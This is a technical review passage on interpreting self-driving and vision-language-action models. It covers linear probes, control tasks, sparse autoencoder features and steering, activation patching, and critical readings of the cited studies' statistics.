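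The test sets are small, with 100 images for each two-class task and distance, all from one town. On average, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 8 percentage points below the measured accuracy. The researchers also tried the simulator-trained probes on nuScenes photographs of pedestrians about 5 m away. Across the six model versions, the presence probes were right in 81.5–97.6% of 168 photographs, and the count probes were right in 61.5–90.4% of 52 photographs. They did not repeat this test for spatial relationship or orientation.

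### Perceptual and cognitive failure

Theodoridis and colleagues then compared each model's answers with the output of a probe on the last token after the last layer. When the model answers wrongly, they call it a perceptual failure if the probe can't read the property either, and a cognitive failure if it can. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the shortest distance. Guessing would score 20% for the count and 50% for the other questions.

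| Question | InternVL3.5: answer | InternVL3.5: probe | DriveFusionQA: answer | DriveFusionQA: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian? | 87.0 | 94.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| How many barrels? | 74.2 | 96.1 | 82.3 | 96.9 |
| Which blinker is on? | 50.0 | 99.9 | 50.0 | 89.2 |
| Which side is the pedestrian on? | 98.0 | 97.9 | 63.0 | 99.0 |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 53.0 | 63.0 | 50.0 | 66.6 |
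| Which way is the bicycle moving? | 50.0 | 79.0 | 50.0 | 79.4 |

The blinker question is a clear case of cognitive failure in both models, and the pedestrian's walking direction is closer to a perceptual failure. However, a perceptual failure can arise outside the vision encoder. At 5 m, the encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL retained some information about walking direction, and the researchers identify the language model as the main bottleneck for orientation at short distances.

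A "cognitive" failure can also come from a simple bias toward one answer. Suppose a model's score for "left" exceeds its score for "right" by 5 when the left blinker is on and by 3 when the right blinker is on. The model always answers "left" and is right half the time, but a probe trained on labelled examples can learn to set the threshold for this difference at 4 and score 100%. The form of the question also affects accuracy. Ovis2.5 fell from 100% to 50% on the blinker question when the researchers left the possible answers out of the prompt and compared the probabilities of "left" and "right".

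Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026), in *Speed in the Blind Spot*, found a similar gap on real video from nuScenes. They trained probes on 6,000 samples from 547 scenes and tested them on 150 other scenes. In three vision-language models, the probes estimated the car's own speed with an average error of 4.7 to 5.8 km/h, while the models' written answers were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h. Always answering with the median speed would give an error of 10.5 km/h.

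They also tested Alpamayo 1.5, but only its question-answering part, without the trajectory expert. The task was to classify speed as stopped, slow or moderate, scored by macro-F1, which weights each class equally and would be 33.3% for random guessing. For the car's own speed, the probe scored 74.4% and the written answers 44.3%. For the speed of a marked vehicle, the scores were 60.7% and 29.7%. Since the expert reads the language model's cache directly, the written answers may understate the information available for planning. NVIDIA trained the model on data derived from nuScenes, so the scenes may not have been new to it.

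### Probes in models that plan a path

In *Interpreting the Planning and Reasoning Ability of Imitation Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025) probed a planner that outputs the car's next small change of position and heading. It takes in lists of vehicles and map elements from Waymo recordings instead of camera images. The researchers trained versions of it on 100 to 10,000 scenes, then trained linear probes on an early and a late attention layer to predict which of 64 grid cells a vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the planner's raw input.

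Probe accuracy for the car's own position was at least 40% at every time step, and the lead over the raw-input probe narrowed as the training set grew. For other vehicles, the lead widened, although F1 scores stayed below 20%. Over the same range of training sets, the rate of collisions with other vehicles in unseen simulated scenes fell from 19.0% to 6.9%, while progress towards the goal levelled off at about 85% after 1,000 training scenes.

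Jeon and colleagues conclude that the planner first learns to plan its own route and gradually learns to reason about other vehicles. The results fit that account, but they cover only five training-set sizes, and many other properties of the planner probably improve with more data. Comparing the 40% with the 1.6% expected from picking one of 64 cells at random makes the result look better than it is, because most cars continue roughly straight ahead and a few cells probably contain most of the correct answers.

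*Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (Babu, Coors and colleagues, 2026) studies ORION, a VLA that takes in six camera views and outputs a three-second trajectory. A planning token at the end of ORION's sequence is the only link between the language model and the planner that produces the trajectory. The planning token is therefore easier to study than Alpamayo 1's handoff token, which the trajectory expert can bypass.

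The researchers trained probes to read the navigation command, one of six, from this token. The language model does not receive the command. The planner outputs one path per command, and the true command only selects among them. Probe accuracy was at chance (16.7%) before the first layer and 97.7% after it. This suggests that the language model's input already contains strong clues to the route, but the way the researchers chose the test frames may have inflated the 97.7% figure.

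### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no training because it reuses the model's own word-prediction step. This step normalises a hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix W that has one row for each vocabulary entry. For the hidden state h_ℓ of an earlier layer, the result is

scores = W · norm(h_ℓ).

Each row of W acts as a fixed linear probe for a word such as "bus". The probe can't overfit the experimenter's scenes, so a clear success is informative.

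A failure of the logit lens is much less informative than a success, because W fits the format of the last layer. Suppose layer 10 represents a bus in coordinate 7, and later layers move this information to coordinate 12, which is the coordinate that W's row for "bus" uses. The logit lens would miss the bus at layer 10, but a trained probe would find it easily. Panda and colleagues' null result on Alpamayo 1 has this weakness.

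Babu and colleagues measured how large this problem can be by applying a logit lens for trajectories: they took ORION's planning token after each of its 32 layers and fed it to the unchanged planner. The average error was lowest, at 2.11 m, after the last layer. The path from layer 1 was worse than the path from the token's initial embedding, which contains nothing about the scene, so the planner's output alone would suggest that layer 1 holds nothing useful.

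They then trained a small network to convert the token's layer-1 state into the format of the last layer. The error fell from 8.51 m to 3.47 m, compared with 2.17 m for the last layer in the same test. A larger network, which read the whole layer-1 sequence, reduced the error to 2.98 m. This network has about 40 million parameters, so it may have done some of the planning itself. The experiment therefore shows that much of the necessary information was available at layer 1, but not that ORION had already computed a path there.

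### Random labels and familiar drives

Hidden states have so many coordinates that a linear probe can fit almost any labels when the training set is small. On a sheet of paper, a straight line can divide three points into two groups in every possible way, unless the points lie on one line. With four points, some divisions are impossible. Thomas Cover's 1965 work gives the general rule that, in d dimensions, a linear classifier can fit every yes-or-no labelling of N points if N is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, which rules out special arrangements such as three points on a line.

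The query token of SMTS has 384 coordinates, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 385 images. It can perfectly separate the originals from the edited versions in 192 matched pairs (384 images), but it could fit random labels just as well. For a larger set of N images, the share of all labellings that a linear probe can fit equals the probability of getting at most 384 heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses. This share is exactly half at 770 images and less than one in a trillion at 1,000.

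Perfect accuracy on a small training set is therefore no evidence about the hidden states. Theodoridis and colleagues trained their two-class probes on 800 images, and Babu and colleagues used about 1,600 frames at a time, both with 4,096 coordinates. Both training sets are well under the limit, so only accuracy on other images counts as evidence. Winter and colleagues first compressed each hidden state to 128 numbers, so 6,000 training samples are ample.

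The test images also have to come from different drives than the training images. Neighbouring frames of one drive show the same street in the same weather, and usually share a navigation command. Babu and colleagues split their data by frame, so a probe could match a test frame to a route in the training data and output that route's command. They acknowledge that this may have raised their 97.7% result. Winter and colleagues split their data by scene, and Theodoridis and colleagues mostly split theirs by town.

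Both images in a matched pair need to be on the same side of the train/test split. If the original is in the training set and the edited copy is in the test set, a probe that has memorised the scene would give the copy the original's label, which is wrong, and accuracy could fall below chance.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can simply memorise. They worked with language models and gave every word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They then defined

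selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe for identifying parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The first layer of the language model, ELMo, had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). A peak in probe accuracy across layers may therefore partly reflect how easily a probe can memorise labels from that layer.

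A driving researcher could give all frames in a drive the same random label to show how well a probe can do by recognising the drive. This control is useful only when training and test frames share drives, because no probe can predict the random label of a new drive. A second control could shuffle the real labels within each drive, which would preserve the number of pedestrian frames per drive but break the link between labels and individual frames. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two similar controls, one that gives each position in a chain of reasoning a random label and one that shuffles the real labels within each position.

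For a quantity such as speed, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) offers a suitable version. Its researchers shuffled the target values ten times, trained a probe each time and computed

error reduction = 1 − (probe error / control error).

The probes of Winter and colleagues reduce the error in estimating the car's own speed by roughly 45–55% when the error of the best constant guess, 10.5 km/h, is used in place of the control error.

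Low selectivity is ambiguous. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, although other tests suggested that it had little capacity to learn the task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that all control accuracy comes from the probe. A hidden state that identifies the word, or the street in a driving model, makes random labels easier to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes more cautiously that low selectivity makes it impossible to tell what the probe has exploited.

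Another baseline is the same network with random weights. Even an untrained network passes on brightness, colour and rough shapes, so a probe may detect a large dark bus in its hidden states. Only the margin over this baseline can reflect what the network learned in training. The raw-input probe of Jeon and colleagues serves a similar purpose. The near-chance scores in the first layers of the CARLA study are also reassuring, because they suggest simple pixel differences were not enough to reveal an object after averaging.

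### Why a readable property may go unused

A probe that passes these checks still does not show that the model uses the property. In the blinker test, a probe read the answer from InternVL3.5's last token with 99.9% accuracy, but the model's own answers were no better than guessing.

Suppose the next step in the network computes u · h, where h is the hidden state and u is a fixed list of weights. Moving h by a small amount ε along the probe's direction w changes the result by ε(u · w). If u and w are at right angles, the result does not change, however accurate the probe is. For example, a hidden state could hold the car's speed in one coordinate and the presence of a pedestrian in another, while the planner uses only the first.

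A probe may also read something that is only correlated with the property. Winter and colleagues trained probes to predict the car's speed three seconds later, with an average error of 7.0 to 8.3 km/h. Using the current speed as the prediction gives an error of only 4.1 km/h, so the probes' result is not evidence that the model anticipates changes in speed. Their probes for current speed scored 55.8–62.3% even when the model was given a single still image, presumably because the road type and surrounding traffic are good clues to speed.

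When the researchers wrote the correct speed into the prompt, the single-image score rose to at least 95.4%, because the probe could recover the speed from the text. Alpamayo 1 and SMTS receive the car's past motion as input, so a successful speed probe on either model would be little evidence of what the model extracts from the images. A pedestrian probe trained on ordinary recordings could rely on past motion too, since drivers slow down for pedestrians. Matched pairs remove this clue because both images in a pair come with the same past motion.

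An experimenter has to change the hidden state to test whether a model uses the information a probe reads from it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore treats linear probing and linear steering, which means pushing a hidden state along a direction to change the output, as separate notions. Theodoridis and colleagues steered their models by adding or subtracting the probes' directions. For the presence of pedestrians and barrels, the models' descriptions changed as intended in 94–100% of valid cases. This criterion is generous, because the researchers tried five strengths per image and needed only one to succeed. For the number of pedestrians in DriveFusionQA, steering worked in only 3 of 38 cases, although a probe could read the number well. All these tests concern scene descriptions, so they provide no evidence about a planned path.

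### When the probe detects the editing tool

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on Counter-nuScenes to distinguish original images from those with an object removed. Only the second group has gone through the image tool, which may have smoothed the texture, removed some camera noise or slightly altered the whole picture. A probe that detects these traces could score as well as one that detects the object's absence.

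Image-editing artifacts affect probes more than trajectory shifts. A faint blur may hardly change the driving model's path but still be present in its hidden states. A probe trained to distinguish original from edited images tends to rely on whatever differs most consistently between them, even if it matters little for driving. The CARLA images avoid this problem because the simulator renders both versions.

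With edited photographs, the researcher can train the probe on originals and removals made with one tool, A, and then test it on other kinds of image from new drives:

| Test image | If the probe detects the pedestrian | If it detects tool A's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian visible, tool A repaints nearby road | "Present" | "Removed" |
| Pedestrian removed with tool B | "Removed" | "Present", if B leaves different traces |
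| Unedited street without a pedestrian | "Removed" | "Present" |

The first row is the most direct test. If the probe labels 95% of real removals as "removed" but also 90% of the harmless edits, it is mainly detecting traces of the editing tool.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses another harmless edit, in which the researchers tell the same editor to preserve the image instead of removing an object. But an editor may leave fewer traces when it copies a picture almost unchanged than when it has to generate a stretch of road, so repainting an area as large as the pedestrian is a stricter control.

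The second tool should work differently from the first. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removed objects with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise, then remade all 1,306 edited scenes with a generative adversarial network. Its main findings held. The paper studied scene descriptions rather than probes, but the same check would work here. For driving images, Manalu and colleagues compared RORem and ObjectClear, which edit single images, with DiffuEraser, which edits video. RORem or ObjectClear could be tool A, and DiffuEraser could be tool B. But if both tools leave the same kind of smooth patch, a probe that detects such patches would pass the second test, so the harmless edits are still necessary.

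Removing the clue before training is better still. The researcher can have the tool erase the pedestrian in one copy and repaint a pedestrian inside the same outline in the other. Both copies then contain traces of editing in the same place, so the probe has to rely mainly on what the tool painted there. If the probe also works on removals by the second tool and on unedited streets, its accuracy is unlikely to come from traces of the first tool.

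## Sparse features that respond to edits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a set of directions, called features, from the hidden states alone. Unlike a probe, it does not require the experimenter to choose and label a property in advance. The experimenter works out what each feature responds to after training. Running the SAE on the hidden states from both images of a matched pair shows which features the edit raised or lowered.

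### How an SAE rewrites a hidden state

A single coordinate of a hidden state often responds to several unrelated properties. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has coordinates by giving each property its own direction. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and the network represents a pedestrian as (1, 0), a red light as (−0.5, 0.87) and a stop sign as (−0.5, −0.87). All three change the first coordinate, so its value alone is hard to interpret. But if only one of the three is present at a time, the direction of the whole vector identifies it.

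An SAE tries to find such directions. For the query token of SMTS, Gagvani and colleagues followed a recipe that Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, had used on robot-control models. They subtract a typical hidden state from each vector, subtract the average of the vector's own coordinates and scale the result to length one. With x as the normalised vector, the SAE computes

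z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x, k))

x̂ = W_dec z = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The learned matrix W_enc gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU replaces any remaining negative scores with zero. The results z are the features' activations. Each column of W_dec is the unit-length direction d of one feature, and the sum of these directions, weighted by the activations, is the reconstruction x̂.

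Let r = x − x̂ be the part that the reconstruction misses. Training minimises

loss = ‖r‖² / C + (1/32) · ‖r − r̂‖² / C,

where C is a constant that sets the scale. The second term deals with dead features, those that have not activated for 500 training steps in a row. It trains them to reconstruct the missing part, with r̂ as their attempt, so that they may become useful again.

Gagvani and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of the four transformer blocks on 415,663 frames. Each SAE has 384 features, of which at most 24 are active at a time. The query token also has 384 coordinates, so these SAEs cannot do what SAEs were originally used for, which is to separate more properties than there are coordinates. Swann and colleagues also chose one feature per coordinate, because larger SAEs had far more dead features and were no easier to interpret.

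### What a matched pair adds

A cosine delta reduces an edit's effect to one number. An SAE gives a signed change for every feature j:

Δzⱼ = z′ⱼ − zⱼ

Suppose removing a pedestrian lowers feature 12 by 0.3, and turning a red light green lowers feature 40 by 0.3. The two edits could produce the same cosine delta, but we can tell them apart by which feature changed.

The sign of the change also helps check for effects of the editing tool. If a feature responds to red lights, turning a light red should raise it and turning a light green should lower it. A feature that rises in both cases is more likely to be responding to traces left by the tool. Gagvani and colleagues made both kinds of edit but don't report this comparison.

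The features may not capture the whole change. The difference between the two normalised hidden states is

x′ − x = Σⱼ Δzⱼ dⱼ + (r′ − r),

and only the sum over features appears in the analysis. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the general caveat that an SAE's encoding is truly reversible only if its reconstruction loss is zero. An SAE that explains 99% of the variance still misses a part about a tenth as long as the typical centred hidden state, since √0.01 = 0.1. An edit that moves the hidden state by 2% could fall entirely within that part. Gagvani and colleagues do not report how accurately their SAEs reconstruct the query token.

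The top-k step can also exaggerate small changes. Suppose feature A ranks 24th with a score of 0.100 and feature B ranks 25th with 0.099. If an edit raises B's score by 0.002, B enters the top 24 and A drops out. A's activation falls from 0.100 to 0, and B's rises from 0 to 0.101. Testing harmless edits would show how often such swaps occur.

### Route commands and images in SMTS

Gagvani and colleagues first looked for groups of features in the last block that tend to be active together. Of the 384 features, they kept the 258 that were active in 0.5% to 50% of the 106,360 validation frames. They linked two features if the correlation between their on/off patterns was at least 0.35, which produced four clusters of 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. With a threshold of 0.20, nearly all the features merged into one cluster, while at 0.40 the four main clusters remained but had fewer members.

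The researchers then assigned each frame to its most active cluster and each cluster to its most common route command. Two clusters matched "straight", one "left" and one "right". This recovered the correct command in 98.3% of frames overall (99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right). For these rates to average 98.3%, between 78% and 89% of the frames must have had the command "straight", so always answering "straight" would be correct for that share of frames.

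More importantly, SMTS uses the route command as one of its inputs when it forms the query token. Finding the command four blocks later shows that the token still contains it and that the SAE represents it clearly, but provides almost no evidence about vision. One "straight" cluster was most active in slow or stationary frames and the other in fast ones, but this also provides almost no evidence about vision, because past motion enters through the query token too.

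In a second experiment, the researchers ran each of 9,000 images with every combination of the three route commands and two invented motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving steadily at 5.96 metres per second. They then divided the variance of the 54,000 resulting sets of feature activations among the image, the route command and the motion history.

| Source | Share of variance |
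|---|---|
| Route command | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Command and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image and command in combination | 7.2% |
| Image and past motion in combination | 6.9% |
| All three in combination | 4.4% |

In a combination, or interaction, the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a red light might change a feature only if the car is moving. The image alone accounts for 14.3% of the variance, and its interactions with other inputs account for another 18.5%. The remaining 67% does not depend on the image.

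This is good evidence that the features depend on the image, with no risk of editing artefacts. But the exact shares depend on the design. The sample has equal numbers of frames recorded under each command, and the model processes every image with all three commands, so the command varies much more than in ordinary driving. The 14.3% also includes every difference between street scenes, such as lighting and road width, not just the objects that matter for safety.

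Gagvani and colleagues take the interactions as a sign that the features combine visual evidence with the command and past motion. The features do combine them, but the top-k step can create interactions even when the hidden state only adds the separate effects. For example, if a red light and a "straight" command each add 0.2 to a feature's score, and the feature needs 0.3 to enter the top 24, it activates only when both are present.

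### Edits to lights, signs and pedestrians

To find features for particular objects, the researchers ran their automatic editing pipeline on 1,000 validation frames and obtained 615 edited images. The main analysis uses 193 edits that change green lights to red, 145 that add pedestrians, 95 that change red lights to green and 46 that add stop signs. Only 14 edits removed a pedestrian.

In one example, the editor turned a green light red, a few features changed strongly, and the planned path went from driving forward to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign changed a different set of features and shortened the path. For each example, the researchers list the five features that changed most relative to their normal variation.

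However, any edit, even one that repaints an empty patch of road, has five largest changes. Without harmless edits for comparison, it is unclear which changes are specific to the light or the sign. Some edits also went wrong. In one published example, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. The researchers do not report how often such failures occurred.

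It is also unclear which edits the later analysis includes, because it averages each feature's change over "successful" edits without defining the term. The paper lists edits that are clearly visible but barely alter the path as one of the pipeline's failure modes. If the researchers left these out, they selected the pairs partly by the planner's response, which would make the features look more relevant to driving than they are.

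All the edit results come from the last block, so they show that some visual changes reach the final query token, but not in which of the four blocks they first appear. Running the other three SAEs on the same pairs could help answer this. It would require identifying features separately in each block, because feature 137 of one SAE has no particular relation to feature 137 of another.

### Steering a feature

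A feature that responds to an edit may still have no effect on the path. To test for an effect, Gagvani and colleagues steered one feature at a time. They replaced its activation zⱼ with

max(0, zⱼ + α sⱼ), for α = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2,

where sⱼ reflects how much the feature normally varies when active. They left the other activations alone, decoded the result into a query token and let the planner produce a path. They did this for each feature in the 64 validation frames where it was most active.

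The proper baseline for such a test is the SAE's reconstruction with nothing changed (α = 0). *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that comparing the steered result with the original hidden state would mix the feature's effect with the reconstruction error.

Steering works for some features. Raising feature 137 to the strongest setting increased braking by 0.715 standard deviations on average, and braking rose in all 64 frames. Yet feature 137 belongs to the cluster associated with fast, straight driving, and the planner braked slightly less than average in that cluster's top 50 frames. Someone who named the feature after its cluster would not have expected it to increase braking.

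For the features most responsive to each edit, the researchers then compared the average change under the edit with the change in braking when they raised the feature through activation steering. They used three edits that should make a car stop: turning a light red, adding a stop sign and adding a pedestrian. Raising a feature that rises when the light turns red should increase braking, and raising one that falls should reduce it. The two changes had matching signs in 61% of cases, and their correlation was r = 0.172.

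Gagvani and colleagues conclude that features that respond to an edit "also tend to produce the expected trajectory change". The tendency is very weak. With a correlation of 0.172, a feature's response to the edits explains only about 3% (0.172²) of the variation in its effect on braking. The sign agreement expected by chance can also differ from 50%. If 70% of the features rose under the edits and steering a feature increased braking for an unrelated 70%, the signs would match 58% of the time by chance.

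The paper does not state how many features went into the correlation. A correlation of 0.172 would need about 130 independent points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Some features probably appear under more than one edit, so the points are unlikely to be fully independent.

A feature's correlation with braking in unedited frames predicted the effect of steering it better than its response to edits did. Across 270 features, the correlation with braking predicted the steering effect with r = 0.434, which accounts for about 19% of the variation. The two analyses cover different sets of features, so the comparison is only rough, but it gives no evidence that edits are a better guide than plain correlations to what a feature does.

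There is also a good reason for individual features to disagree. For small changes, an edit's total effect on braking is roughly

Σⱼ gⱼ Δzⱼ,

where gⱼ is the effect of raising feature j by one unit. Suppose a red light raises features A and B by one unit each, and steering A adds 3 units of braking while steering B removes 1. The car brakes by 2 units more, as it should, but only one of the two features has the expected sign. A low sign agreement is therefore compatible with a correct response to red lights. It does mean that a list of the features that changed most is a poor explanation of why the car stopped. A better test would copy the edited run's values for a few features into the original run and measure how much of the braking appears.

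Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to improve the planner, by training a small network to correct the scores of the 50 candidate paths. This reduced the average displacement error by 3.44%, or about 5 cm. The same network reduced it by 2.74% when given the original hidden state, and by 2.86% with an encoder of the same size trained from scratch on the task. The SAE's advantage is about 1 cm, and the researchers report no repeated training runs. Because the SAE computes the features from the hidden state, they can at most make some of its information easier to use.

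### Suppressing features in trajectory-scoring planners

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) applied SAEs to two larger planners, GTRS and iPad. Like SMTS, both score a set of candidate paths and choose the best. The SAE sits directly before the scoring module, where the model holds one vector for each candidate, so a feature can be active for one path and inactive for another in the same scene.

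GTRS has separate scoring heads for properties such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. To find the features that matter to each head, Motzkus and Bernhard first computed a quick estimate called an attribution:

attribution = (∂f / ∂zⱼ) · (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here f is the head's output, the derivative measures how sensitive that output is to feature j, and z̄ⱼ is the feature's average activation. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the feature's activation, so the researchers tested the highest-ranking features directly by replacing each one's activation with its average and measuring how much the head's output changed. This intervention reduces the risk of selecting features that ranked highly only because of an error in the estimate.

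One group of features was active when a car was ahead. These features influenced all the heads, including the one that predicts whether a path complies with traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the model has learned a correlation, since a car close ahead often means a junction or a red light. An edit that removed the car but left the traffic light unchanged would test this more directly.

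The researchers also removed whole inputs. In the iPad planner, removing the rear camera left the feature activations unchanged, and they found no measurable gradient from the prediction to that camera. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that the trained planner does not use the rear camera.

The final experiment set three features in GTRS to zero in every scene: feature 177, which had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71, which were closely correlated with it. This raised the model's score on the NAVSIM benchmark from 0.496 to 0.593. The score, called the EPDMS, combines safety, rule-following and progress.

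| Measure | SAE, unmodified | Three features set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Stays in drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original planner scored 0.524, and inserting the SAE lowered that score. The improvement is therefore 0.096 over the planner with the SAE inserted, but only 0.069 over the original.

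Even that improvement is hard to attribute to the three features, because the choice of SAE alone changes the score by more. Motzkus and Bernhard inserted top-k SAEs of different sizes into GTRS without suppressing anything:

| Features | Active at a time | Variance explained | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | – | – | 0.524 |
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
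| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

The planner's scores range from 0.418 to 0.552. An SAE that explains 98.1% of the variance can still lower the planner's score by a fifth, apparently because the missing 1.9% contains something important for ranking paths. With the largest SAE, the planner scored higher than the original, although nobody had chosen any feature to suppress.

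The fall in progress suggests that much of the safety gain came from slower driving. With the features suppressed, the planner chose slower, more cautious paths, and slower cars leave the road and hit things less often. Motzkus and Bernhard acknowledge this trade-off. Suppressing three other influential features would show whether the choice of features matters. The researchers could also penalise fast paths in the original planner until progress fell by the same amount, then compare the safety scores.

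The paper does not identify what feature 177 detects or state whether the features were selected on different scenes from those used for the final score. The experiment shows that changing a few features can change a planner's general driving style, but it does not explain a particular decision.

### Forecasting models without camera images

Researchers have also steered models that use past positions and maps to predict how road users will move. These models take no images, so the results aren't evidence about visual edits, but they show how steering works in traffic prediction.

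In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) used linear probes to check that such models represent speed, acceleration, direction and type of road user. They then built control vectors. For speed, they subtracted the hidden states of slow road users from those of fast ones and took the main direction of the differences. Adding a multiple of this vector to the hidden states made the predicted road user go faster or slower.

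They also computed the differences between SAE features and decoded the result into a control vector. This raised the correlation between the strength of steering and the change in speed only slightly, from 0.988 to 0.993, so an SAE was hardly necessary for this purpose.

The control vectors pointed in similar directions. The angle between the vectors for speed and acceleration was only 11.5 degrees, and the angle between the vectors for speed and the change from pedestrian to vehicle was 10.9 degrees. Steering towards "faster" was therefore almost the same as steering towards "more like a vehicle", so a successful change in speed does not show that the vector represents speed alone.

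In *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger SAE, with 49,152 features, on a small version of the forecasting model Wayformer. Only 26,999 of the features ever activated. The scenes that most strongly activated feature 6958 all showed left turns, and raising its activation pushed predictions towards the left in unrelated scenes.

Just replacing the hidden state with its reconstruction moved the forecast by 26 cm on average. The shift in the model's preferred path may be larger, because the researchers measured from the original preferred path to the closest of the new predictions. They consider 26 cm low compared with the model's average error of 135 cm. But it is large for comparing matched pairs, because the average object removal in Alpamayo 1 shifted the path by 41 cm, and many removals shifted it by much less than 26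 cm.

### Concepts that the designers choose

An alternative is to build named concepts into the planner. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) does this with a planner from the self-driving company Motional that takes in a list of detected objects instead of images. The paper replaces the planner's last layer with a classifier for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", followed by a new layer that scores paths from the concepts alone.

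Unlike with an SAE, the designers choose the concepts in advance, and every decision has to pass through them. In simulation, the driving metrics changed by less than 1%. But the labels were unreliable, with an average precision of 23% and a recall of 77%. The concept units determine the path, but a unit may respond to much more than the concept it is named after.

A test on a real car shows how this can still be useful. The car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver thought the cone was the cause. The active concept was "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place and the concept rose in the same way. This matched pair ruled out the cone as the cause but did not reveal what had triggered the concept.

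### Labels from the most active examples

People usually name an SAE feature by looking at the examples where it is most active. Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues found that this sometimes left several possible meanings. Judging by its top examples, one feature could have represented dense traffic, many nearby cars or pedestrians on the pavement. Another seemed to respond to a single recorded scenario.

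Swann and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in robot models, where most of their features corresponded to memorised sequences from particular training demonstrations. One way they identify such features is by measuring coverage, the share of separate episodes in which a feature activates at least once. A similar measure would help with SMTS, because Gagvani and colleagues describe each cluster by its 50 most active validation frames but don't state how many drives these frames come from. If the frames come from only two drives, it is unsurprising that they all share a route command.

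Top examples also leave out most of a feature's activity. The 50 strongest frames may all show red lights, while the feature is weakly active in thousands of frames without one. A matched pair tests the "red light" label better, because only the light is meant to change. But an edit can't fully separate things that always occurred together in training. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes this problem in robot models, where each learned feature mixes an object with its usual location. A driving model's "stop sign" feature might likewise represent the whole appearance of a junction.

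Steering a feature may also have different effects in different scenes. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many texts and compared the changes in a language model's output. Few features changed the output in a consistent direction. In SMTS, the researchers steered each feature only in the frames where it was already most active, so its effect in other scenes is unknown.

The features also depend on how the SAE is trained. A different size, value of k or random seed can produce different features from the same hidden states, and Gagvani and colleagues used one setting and one seed. Hoang and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs with random weights performed about as well as trained ones at causal editing. They also cite evidence that simpler methods often steer language models better than SAE features.

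Gagvani and colleagues could use their existing data to steer SMTS with features from a random SAE and, separately, with the average difference between the hidden states of the original and edited images. For red lights, they could compute the average difference on half of the image pairs and test it on the other half. If it produced more reliable braking than any single SAE feature, the SAE would add little to the explanation of how SMTS responds to red lights.

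## Activation patching: testing whether a difference matters

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one that the network computed for another input, whereas steering shifts the state by an amount the experimenter chooses. The experimenter copies a hidden state from the run on the original image into the run on the edited one and measures how much of the original path is restored. If copying one token's state at layer 20 restores most of the path, the difference between the two runs in that state affects the path, even if its cosine delta is small.

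### The procedure

Suppose an edit has removed a pedestrian. The experimenter then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the original image and save its hidden states and its path.
2. Run it on the edited image with the same random noise and save the path.
3. Run it on the edited image again, but at one layer and token, replace the hidden state with the one saved in step 1. Let the rest of the network continue from there.
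4. Compare the new path with the other two.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), a study of robot arms, scores the result with a formula that also suits driving. Write each path as one long list of coordinates, τ. Then

share restored = (τ_patched − τ_edited) · (τ_original − τ_edited) / ‖τ_original − τ_edited‖².

The share is 0 if the patch moves the path no closer to the original, and 1 if it fully restores the original path. It can also be negative or exceed 1.

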